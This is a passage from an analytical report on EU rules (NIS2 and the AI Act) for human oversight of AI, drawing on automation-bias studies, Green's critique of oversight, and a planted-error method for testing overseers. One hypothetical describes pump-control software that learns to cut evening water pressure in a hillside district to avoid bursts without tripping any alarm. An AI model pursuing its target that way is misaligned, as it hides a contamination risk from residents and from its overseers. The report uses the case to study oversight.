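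The supply chain security requirement concerns the AI system's provider. Article 21(3) requires an organisation to consider the specific vulnerabilities of each direct supplier and the quality of its products. Under the regulation, contracts should, where appropriate, require suppliers to report relevant incidents without undue delay and give the customer a right to audit the supplier or receive audit reports. The water company could use the contract negotiations to obtain what its overseers need under the AI Act, such as a list of the sensor faults that cause the software to produce wrong outputs.

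The regulation also restricts suppliers' remote access. Suppliers may connect only after requesting authorisation and only for a set time. The company must document changes to its software and, to the extent the risks require, test them before they go live. This matters for AI because a provider that could replace the model overnight would leave operators supervising a system whose weaknesses they had not learned.

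Article 21(2)(f) requires procedures to assess whether the measures work. Moulinos and Theocharidou suggest several indicators, including how many employees have attended training and how long the organisation takes to respond to incidents. Of these two, only response time would show that an operator who attended training cannot find the stop control. They advise assessing all measures once a year, and reassessing those for a particular system after a significant change to it. Where possible, the assessors should not come from the department under review.

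The regulation's rules on staff security call for ways to hire qualified people, such as written tests or certificate checks, and for a review at least once a year of who holds which role. They also require background checks, as far as feasible, where a role makes them necessary.

Access control determines what those people can do on the system, and it can interfere with oversight. The regulation requires companies to give each user only the access the job needs, to log users out after a period of inactivity and to block them after a number of failed login attempts. It allows shared accounts only where they are necessary and approved. These rules are sensible for an office computer but can cause problems at a control desk. An operator who watches the screens for an hour without touching anything could be logged out, and one who repeatedly mistypes a password in an emergency could lose access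 to the pumps.

The company can avoid this because it sets the periods and limits itself, and it can approve a shared account for the control room on operational grounds. A physical stop control that needs no login would be safer still.

### Running the pumps by hand

The duty to provide for manual operation has to come from the business continuity requirement in Article 21(2)(c), because neither Article 21 nor the Implementing Regulation mentions manual operation. If the water supply would fail whenever the AI system is off, the company needs another way to run the pumps, which for most waterworks means having staff run them.

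Two provisions in the regulation come close to this. A continuity plan must cover, where appropriate, the return to normal from "temporary measures". Companies must also have at least partial redundancy, or spare capacity, in "personnel with the necessary responsibility, authority and competence". That wording is very similar to the AI Act's rule on overseers, but the AI Act requires a capable person to oversee the system, while the continuity rule requires enough capable people for the service to survive a disruption. To achieve this, Moulinos and Theocharidou suggest job rotation, backup assignments and emergency drills.

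The need is greater for pumps than for most office software. In *Cyber security of OT networks*, a survey of security in industrial control systems, Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out that availability comes before confidentiality in these systems. Even pausing a control loop for a security update can put the process into an unsafe state. Halting the AI is not enough to make the water network safe, because a person or another system has to take over the pumps at once.

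The regulation's list of contents for a continuity plan includes roles, resources, the order of recovery, and the conditions for starting and ending the plan. For the water company, these become practical questions:

- Who may declare the AI system out of use, and on what signs?
- Which pumps and valves do the operators take over first?
- Where do they get reliable readings if the software failed because its sensors were wrong?
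- How many people does manual operation take, and how soon can more arrive at night?
- Who decides that the software may take control again, and after what checks?

Checking staffing can show that a fallback plan would not work in practice. If manual operation takes two people and the eight-hour night shift has one, the company has no adequate fallback for a third of the week. It could add a second operator, keep one on call nearby, or simplify the task so that one person can keep the network stable until help arrives.

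Drills are the natural way to find out, and the regulation requires companies to test their continuity plans. Moulinos and Theocharidou count a tabletop discussion as the simplest form of simulation. Such a discussion could reveal that the plan names a manager who has left, but the company would have to switch the software off under controlled conditions to learn whether an operator who has not touched the pumps for a year can still keep the pressure steady.

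Article 26 of the AI Act does not require a deployer to be able to do the work without the AI system. This hardly matters for the hotel group, because its recruiters can go back to reading applications and the only consequence is delay. At the water company, an operator with full legal authority to stop the system might reasonably hesitate if nobody could run the pumps without it.

### Two training duties

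Both laws require training, but they start from opposite ends of the organisation.

| | NIS2, Article 20(2) | NIS2, Article 21(2)(g) | AI Act, Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Members of the management body | Not specified, in practice the staff | Each overseer of a high-risk system |
| **Subject** | Identifying risks and assessing security practices | Basic cyber hygiene and cybersecurity | Whatever overseeing that system requires |
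| **Force** | Mandatory for the board; member states only "encourage" similar training for employees | Mandatory as a minimum measure | Mandatory from December 2027 for Annex III systems |

Suppose the water company has trained all its directors well but nobody in the control room. It meets Article 20(2), which only encourages training for employees. But it breaches Article 21(2)(g), which makes cybersecurity training a minimum measure, and Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires the overseers to be trained.

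In a more likely but harder case, the operators have completed an online course on passwords and phishing emails but have learned nothing about the pump software. This breaches the AI Act just as clearly. Under NIS2, the company could argue that it has provided cybersecurity training, which is all that point (g) mentions. The better view is that such training is not enough, because Article 21(1) requires measures that suit the risks, and a wrong response to a failing control system is one of the main risks a waterworks faces.

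The Implementing Regulation supports this view, although it does not bind the company. It requires companies to give employees training relevant to their jobs, including how to operate the systems securely and what to do when something goes wrong, and to assess whether that training works. Moulinos and Theocharidou would also teach staff to recognise unexpected system behaviour and to report failures in automated processes. That comes fairly close to training an overseer, but an overseer also has to judge whether to intervene.

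In the reverse case, the control room is well trained but the board is not. The company may comply fully with Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which does not mention boards, but it breaches Article 20(2) of NIS2. Because the board approves the measures, directors who do not understand the risk may refuse to pay for the second night operator. The company therefore needs to train both its operators and its board, while the hotel group, which is outside NIS2, has no equivalent duty to train its board.

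### What studies of implementation have found

There is still little research on how organisations put NIS2 into practice. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026) describes the most detailed recent case, at Celbi, a Portuguese pulp mill that belongs to the forestry group Altri. The three, one of whom works for Altri, helped the mill prepare for the directive. They mapped 29 recitals and 18 article references to the mill's situation, held one-hour group interviews with its staff, and compared the results with its existing practices. They identified ten areas for further work and produced 13 guidance documents.

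Only secure software development received a high priority. Staff training and awareness and incident reporting received a low priority, and none of the ten areas concerned continuity or running the plant by hand. The mapping also placed the board's duty to approve and oversee the measures among background considerations, separate from the measures.

The method favoured topics that the company had not recently worked on, so a low rank may mean that a topic was already being addressed, and it does not show that the mill neglects its operators. The mill's cybersecurity team also did most of the ranking, and a plant manager might have ranked things differently. Still, the case suggests how a project led by IT staff can produce a long list of security work that hardly mentions the control room.

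Galvão and colleagues also report a study by de Wit of two Belgian manufacturers of medical supplies. Using a national self-assessment tool, both companies rated themselves higher on carrying out security measures than on documenting them. These self-ratings are weak evidence of how secure either company is, but the pattern is plausible for manual operation. Experienced operators may know exactly how to run a plant by hand without a written procedure, and that knowledge is lost when they retire.

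Seeba and colleagues studied the text of the directive, not how it is applied. They identified six roles with an interest in the results of security evaluations, including the supervisory authority and the organisation itself, and wrote ten short statements of what those roles need. They deliberately left out the internal structure of organisations, so the roles do not include an operator or overseer.

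None of this work examined the oversight of an AI system. The Portuguese team also did not collect before-and-after figures for the project, so the effect of their guidance is unknown even for ordinary cybersecurity.

### Does NIS2 add anything to AI oversight?

NIS2 arguably supplies the operational discipline that the AI Act lacks. The AI Act requires a deployer to assign capable people and support them, but it does not expressly require drills, a deputy for when the overseer is ill, or a decision by the board. NIS2 requires continuity planning and regular checks on whether measures work, and it makes the board accountable for the result. Under Article 21(4), an organisation that finds it falls short of the minimum measures must correct this without undue delay.

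NIS2 also covers AI systems that may fall outside the AI Act's oversight rules, such as the pressure-control software of a medium-sized water supplier that is not a critical entity. The supplier would still have to plan for that software's failure.

The opposing argument is that an AI system can treat people badly without any of the events NIS2 protects against. Recital 79 describes these as events that could compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that depend on network and information systems. If the water company used the hotel group's ranking software, and the software marked down applicants with career gaps, the system would be running normally, with its data intact and confidential. NIS2 would give the company no reason to intervene, and access controls would even protect the unfair ranking from interference.

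The two arguments concern different kinds of harm, and each is largely right about its own. For recruitment, NIS2 adds almost nothing to oversight beyond keeping the software secure. For pumps it adds a great deal, because a wrong command from the software can quickly disrupt the service. If such a command bursts a main and cuts off the water, the absence of an attacker should make no difference, since the all-hazards approach includes system failures.

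Some bad decisions about pumps would still not trigger the company's incident procedure. Suppose the software learns to prevent bursts by lowering the pressure every evening in one hillside district. The supply never stops and no reading crosses an alarm threshold, so the procedure may never start. The operator overseeing the system under the AI Act would still need to notice the low pressure, because it creates a risk of contamination.

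## Competence: what an overseer must be able to do, and how well people do it

To notice the low evening pressure in the hillside district, the water company's operator needs domain knowledge, including how a water network behaves and why low pressure is dangerous. The operator also has to know the limits of the software, including what its alarms do not cover, and the situation that evening, such as whether a repair crew has closed a nearby valve, which would explain the drop.

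An operator who lacks any part of this knowledge may well leave the pressure as it is. An experienced engineer who is new to the software may assume it would have raised an alarm. Someone who knows the software well but has just come on shift may blame the reading on repairs that ended at noon.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence but does not divide competence in this way. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that Article 14 helps determine what is necessary. The abilities Article 14 lists draw on all three kinds of knowledge. An overseer cannot interpret an output correctly without knowing the domain, or judge whether to override it without knowing the situation.

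The right mix of skills depends on the overseer's role. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) compares a doctor who uses an AI system to choose treatments with an auditor who checks the same system for bias. The doctor must be competent both in medicine and in working with the system, while the auditor may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. At the hotel group, the recruiter must know what makes a good receptionist, and whoever reviews the monthly pattern must know how to compare selection rates.

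### Competence, training and AI literacy

Article 26(2) lists competence, which means being able to do the task, separately from training, which means having been taught it. A course certificate is therefore not proof of competence, and competence does not replace training. An operator with twenty years at the pumps may oversee the software very well, but a company that never trained them on it would struggle to show it had met the training requirement.

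AI literacy is broader and shallower than the competence an overseer needs. The Act defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. The Article 4 duty covers staff who work with any AI system, including a hotel employee who writes advertisements with a chatbot.

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that wording. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They must take into account these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people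 on whom the systems will be used. A new sentence adds that the obligation does not require them to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

An employer might argue that this also lowers the standard for overseers, because understanding AI is part of an overseer's competence and it would be odd to require a level of understanding under one article that nobody has to guarantee under another. If a hotel group's recruiter turned out not to understand the scores, the group could cite the new sentence and the course it had paid for.

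The argument is weak. The new sentence begins with "This obligation", which limits it to Article 4, and the same regulation amends Articles 25 and 27 but leaves Article 26 unchanged. The drafting history also counts against the argument, because the legislators considered a literacy standard for overseers and adopted a different one. Laux records that the European Parliament wanted Article 14 to require a "sufficient level of AI literacy" from overseers, whereas the final Article 26(2) requires competence.

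Article 26(2) therefore still requires the assigned person to be able to do this particular job, although missing a single fault does not prove that they can't. The amendment may be unhelpful in practice, because Article 4 is the only one of the two duties in force until December 2027. An organisation that designs its training around Article 4 may end up with a general AI course that does not prepare a recruiter to question a low score given because of a career gap.

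### Automation bias and its opposite

Knowledge helps only if the overseer uses it, and automation bias is the best-known reason why people do not. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on earlier psychology research to describe two forms of this bias. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite contradictory evidence. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

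A recruiter who invites a weak candidate because of a high score makes a commission error. An operator who overlooks a falling pressure curve when the pump software shows no warning makes an omission error. Omission errors are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the person to think.

People can also trust a system too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Laux cites research that found it in both laypeople and experts, even when the algorithm was visibly more accurate than a human. Laux also suggests that untrained overseers may be more likely to defer to the system, and experts to rely too heavily on their own judgment. Training that only makes people suspicious of the system could therefore replace too much trust with too little.

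### Awareness of the bias and control of its causes

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Act appears to be the first EU legislation to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, and the legislative history does not explain why.

They mainly object that the Act addresses awareness of automation bias rather than its causes. Psychological research links the bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability for results, the social environment and the way a screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest, but Article 26 does not mention the bias. The Act also does not treat a design that encourages over-reliance as a reason to classify a system as high-risk.

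Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than include a paragraph in the manual warning that people tend to trust computers too much, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that deployers must enable awareness of this tendency as far as they control its causes, since the "necessary" competence and support in Article 26(2) should reflect the aim of Article 14. They call this reading plausible, and no court has tested it.

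Awareness is also hard to verify. A single bad decision rarely shows that the bias influenced it, because a recruiter may have accepted a low score for good reasons. In recruitment, people may also disagree about the correct result. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats a ranking as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the ranking fails the test, but an employer might still consider the process fair because so few people were involved. EU discrimination law does not require the overseer to apply the provider's 80% threshold.

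They propose that technical standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, cover all relevant biases, and bind deployers as well as providers. This would keep the requirement up to date, but it would also make the requirement subject to the disagreements in that research. A small employer would need considerable help to apply the requirement.

### Recruiters and lenders who knew the system could discriminate

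The experiment closest to the hotel group's situation comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

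The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Both systems showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

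The researchers also told the professionals which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The warning had no visible effect, since the professionals followed both systems equally often. Professionals who decided without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, while the generic AI led its users to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants.

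Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, because people followed the advice so little. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They would have earned more by following either system. The two findings are compatible because, although each person mostly ignored the advice, the little influence it had pushed everyone in the same direction, and across hundreds of choices this changed which group lost out.

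The professionals were not necessarily careless. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one in the researchers' tests (about 91% against 85%), so someone who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. An employer's targets can create the same temptation. In later interviews with 13 participants, people said that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

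The experiment tests fairly directly whether awareness of bias is enough to prevent discrimination. The professionals knew the system was biased, could see the bias's effect on each grade and were free to disagree, yet the results were still discriminatory. However, choosing between two short profiles for a few euros is very different from filling a real vacancy, and the participants could not interview anyone or ask for a missing document.

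### Clinicians who received wrong advice

Medicine offers more recent experiments, many with correct answers that are less open to dispute. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

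Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice, an 18.3-point difference after adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group had consulted ChatGPT.

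Half the cases in the flawed group came with unaltered advice, so the misleading advice probably did more harm in the other half than the group averages show. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Physicians working alone might also have scored below 84.9%. Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to misleading advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

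A study by Dratsch and colleagues produced a more dramatic result, and the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as the clearest experimental estimate of the bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

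| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Domain knowledge helped. The most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right despite a wrong suggestion, but they were still wrong more often than not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a separate simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI. The same review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with a wrong output, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check.

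Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments.

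*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis. Pathologists' accuracy fell in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) after they saw the AI's answer, but the AI was wrong in only 120. Twelve of the 32 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. If all 12 were among the 120, as the definition suggests, wrong AI answers misled pathologists about one time in ten.

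Much of the contrast comes from how often the system was wrong. The AI erred in about 2% of the lung cases, while the researchers made 30% of the later mammogram suggestions wrong and half of the recommendations in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial. An overall figure such as 0.6% mainly reflects the AI's accuracy. Judging the overseer requires the results from the cases where the AI was wrong.

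The same caution applies to a figure cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026). In a 2023 study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This share does not show how often the clinicians made errors. If the AI prevented most other mistakes, the share could be high even though patients were better off.

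### Whether training, explanations or warnings help

Training is the remedy the Act mentions most directly, but the evidence for it is disappointing. Green cites a 2010 review which found that automation bias persists after training, and even after instructions to verify the system's output. The Pakistani trial is consistent with this. Training can still help, because an operator who has never learned that a sensor can freeze is unlikely to recognise a frozen one. But it teaches people about the domain and the system more easily than it changes how they behave when a plausible answer is already on the screen.

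Explanations have a similar record. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Green's review includes studies in which explanations increased trust in wrong recommendations, and one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by a group of researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

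An explanation shows how the system reached its answer, but not whether the answer is right. A recruiter who reads that an applicant lost points for "limited recent experience" may find this reasonable and not realise that the applicant was on parental leave.

More specific warnings may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light derived from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

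The physicians in both groups had received AI training, so the improvement came from the design of the display. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's view that design is a cause worth regulating. The trial cannot show which part of the display helped. The traffic light also has a drawback: the overseer depends on a second set of models. If those models fail on the same cases as the first, the light will be green when it should be red, and the overseer may be less alert than without it.

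### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which AI was used to determine whether one or two radiologists should read the images and to help them detect cancers.

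The AI-supported programme detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard one. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The radiologists also had less reading to do.

The trial also offers indirect evidence on omission errors. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment, including tumours that the AI failed to flag and the radiologist then missed. If radiologists had looked less carefully whenever the AI flagged nothing, these cancers should have become more common. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of 20% or more with reasonable confidence.

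This is consistent with the study by Dratsch and colleagues, which measured what radiologists do when the AI's suggestion is wrong. The Swedish trial measured how well the whole programme worked with an AI that was usually right. Radiologists in Sweden may also have followed some wrong suggestions, but the programme would still have found more cancers overall if the AI caught more than it caused them to miss.

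The overall result matters most to a hospital choosing a screening method, but it is not quite enough for Article 14, which concerns the risks that remain when the system errs. A programme can detect more cancers in total even if its radiologists rarely correct the AI, and that increase would do little for patients whose tumours the AI tends to miss.

Everyday use may also be less worrying than laboratory results suggest. In a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information for specialists, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help, so the doctors had apparently not simply copied its assessments. But the study did not insert errors, so it does not show whether the doctors would have caught one.

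### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan when he wrote the paper, draws a much harsher conclusion from the earlier evidence. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms, among them the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. His argument runs as follows:

1. Policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions. They assume that people are able to do this.
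2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do it reliably. They misjudge the quality of outputs, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.
3. Oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility largely in place.
4. The requirement still reassures politicians and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that they should have improved or rejected.

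Green concludes that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. (They also shift blame onto front-line staff, in his view, which raises questions about authority more than competence.)

Much of the evidence for the claim about people's abilities comes from policing and the courts. Police in London judged three times as many of a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also reports an exception, in which staff who screened child welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors.

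Green uses *State v. Loomis* to show how oversight legitimises a system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when passing sentence. The court required a written list of concerns about the program and relied on judges to use their discretion. Green finds this incoherent. If the score may only support a sentence the judge would have passed anyway, there is no reason to use it, and if it is meant to improve sentencing, it has to influence the judge.

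Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the system. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, Green would have the agency improve it or stop using it.

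### Replies to Green

Laux accepts much of the evidence but not the general conclusion. He argues that nobody can yet say how reliable human overseers are in general, because people both over-rely and under-rely on algorithms, and the balance depends on the task. He also separates two problems that Green's argument treats as one: overseers may lack competence, or they may have the wrong incentives, for example because of boredom, lack of time or money. Training can help with competence, but it does little to change the incentives of a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly.

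Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, much as democracies limit the power of officials they do not fully trust. He sets out six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. Justification means testing whether overseers can do the job, which is close to Green's own proposal. Laux adds that such tests work better for injuries than for fairness.

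Periodical mandates require an AI system's auditors to change regularly so that they do not grow too close to the company that pays them. Laux concedes that this can reduce competence, because each new auditor has to learn the system. Collective decisions put several people in charge, so that one person's bias or bad motive has less influence.

The principle of collective decisions is less convincing as a safeguard against automation bias than against other faults. Individual biases cancel out when they point in different directions, but a wrong score shown with high confidence biases every reader in the same direction. Two recruiters who both see the score first may agree on the same mistake. Hiding the score at first would help, as with the recruiter's random sample.

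Laux wrote about the draft Act, mainly with public bodies in mind. A private water company has no electorate to approve its software, but its board could demand the same evidence before buying the software. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine take a similar middle position. They cite cases where oversight worked, such as British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and conclude that the law should require tests of human oversight.

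Green's definition of "human oversight" is also narrower than the AI Act's. It covers only a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Article 14 shows that the Act's concept is wider, and oversight is only one of the Act's safeguards. Evidence that people are bad at judging single scores does not show that they are bad at noticing, in a monthly comparison, that the system rejects nearly everyone with a career gap.

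### Which premises the newer evidence supports

Green's claim that policies assume people can oversee algorithms is still largely true of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight but does not specify how to establish that it works.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the claim about people's abilities. In both the Joint Research Centre's experiment and the Pakistani trial, trained or experienced people let a system's faults through, in the former even after an explicit warning. The stronger claim, that people cannot do the job, goes too far. Very experienced radiologists got nearly half their ratings right when given a wrong suggestion, most wrong answers in the lung trial apparently misled nobody, and a better display improved the physicians' scores. How well people oversee a system depends on their experience, the design and how often the system fails.

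The Swedish trial weakens the argument that AI systems are harmful because their overseers are fallible, since a programme can improve on existing practice even if its staff miss some of the AI's errors. It does not weaken Green's remedy, because a randomised comparison of people doing the real task with and without the AI is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce.

None of these experiments tested whether oversight rules lead organisations to adopt worse systems. That would require a study of purchasing decisions. In *Loomis*, a court used human discretion to justify allowing a doubtful tool, but this is one case, and the court might have allowed the tool anyway. The claim is plausible, and the newer evidence has neither confirmed nor refuted it.

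The hotel group can learn a good deal from this research, because its recruiter does roughly what the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. The research is less useful to the water company, whose operator watches a continuous process and mostly has to notice what the software has failed to flag. Almost all the experiments asked people to judge one case at a time with the AI's answer in front of them, so the company cannot use figures from hospitals to estimate how often its night shift would spot a stuck sensor.

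## Testing competence with planted errors

The water company cannot infer from hospital studies what share of errors its night shift catches, but it can measure this itself. The most direct way is to plant wrong outputs in the overseers' work and count how many they catch. Neither the AI Act nor NIS2 prescribes such a test, although the NIS2 duty to check whether security measures work comes close. An organisation would have to design the test itself, but it can adapt most of the methods from airport security and psychology.

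### Why certificates and override rates prove little

A course certificate is weak evidence of competence, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice was wrong. The override rate, the share of outputs that an overseer rejects, looks more informative because it comes from real work. But a low rate may mean that the system is good or that the overseer is not paying attention. Take two recruiters who each override about 5% of a system's outputs:

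- The first has a system that is wrong in 5% of cases. She catches 80% of the errors and overrides 1% of the correct outputs.
- The second has a system that is wrong in 20% of cases. He catches 20% of the errors and overrides 1.2% of the correct outputs.

The two recruiters have the same override rate, but the first lets an error through in 1% of all cases and the second in 16%. The override rate depends on how often the system fails, how well the overseer notices errors, and how often the overseer overrides correct outputs. Planting errors lets a tester measure these three separately, because the tester knows which outputs are wrong.

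### Running the test

1. List the system's known failures, using the provider's instructions, past incidents and the organisation's own trials, and choose the errors from that list. Include hard ones as well as obvious ones.
2. Write down beforehand what counts as a catch, how long the overseer has and what result is good enough. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible.
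3. Insert the errors into ordinary work without announcing when.
4. Record every catch and every false override, meaning a correct output that the overseer rejected. A second person should check the apparent false overrides, because some of them will be real errors that nobody had planted.
5. Make sure that no planted case affects a real person.
6. Tell the overseer the result, and repeat the test after a system update, since a new version may fail in new ways.

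To protect real people, the hotel group should not lower a real applicant's score to see whether the recruiter notices. It can use invented applicants instead. An invented applicant in the top 30 pushes a real one down to 31st place, so the recruiter has to read one more application. Someone who knows about the test must also remove the invented applicants before any invitations go out.

Planted errors are harder to use safely at the water company. A planted command must never reach a real pump, and even a false reading on the live screen is dangerous, because a good operator would respond by changing the real network. It is safer to replay recorded data on a training copy of the control desk while a colleague runs the network. The operator then knows it is a test, which makes the result look better than it would on an ordinary night. Long, mostly uneventful sessions reduce this effect but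 do not remove it.

A control room also has no separate "cases" to count. The company could divide each session into ten-minute periods, so that a period with a planted fault gives a catch or a miss, and a period without one gives a false override or none. (How quickly the operator can bring the pumps to a safe state is a separate question, which calls for timed drills.)

### Catch rate, false override rate and d′

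The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the overseer catches, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Neither means much alone. For example, a recruiter who overrides everything has a catch rate of 100%, but also a false override rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, combines the two rates. Gaube and colleagues apply it to oversight, describing the overseer as someone who gathers evidence of a problem until there is enough to justify intervening. Faulty outputs usually give more of this evidence than correct ones, but the two overlap. As Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain, a person's results therefore depend both on how well they can tell the two apart and on how much evidence they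 want before they object. The index d′ ("d-prime") is meant to measure only the ability to tell them apart:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. An overseer who catches 80% of errors and overrides 10% of correct outputs has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. An overseer who overrides 30% of wrong outputs and 30% of correct ones has a d′ of 0, because the overrides are unrelated to whether the output is wrong.

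The table compares four overseers and shows what each would do with 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong.

| Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | Errors missed | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 4 | 98 |
| 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 10 | 17 |
| 90% | 25% | 2.0 | 2 | 245 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 14 | 294 |

The first two have the same d′, but the second misses more than twice as many errors. That difference could matter more than 81 unnecessary interventions to a water company, but perhaps not to a hotel group. An organisation should therefore base its standard on the two rates and use d′ to interpret them. If the catch rate is low but d′ is high, the overseer can see the errors but is reluctant to act, so clearer instructions on when to intervene may help. If d′ is low, the overseer needs better training or a better display.

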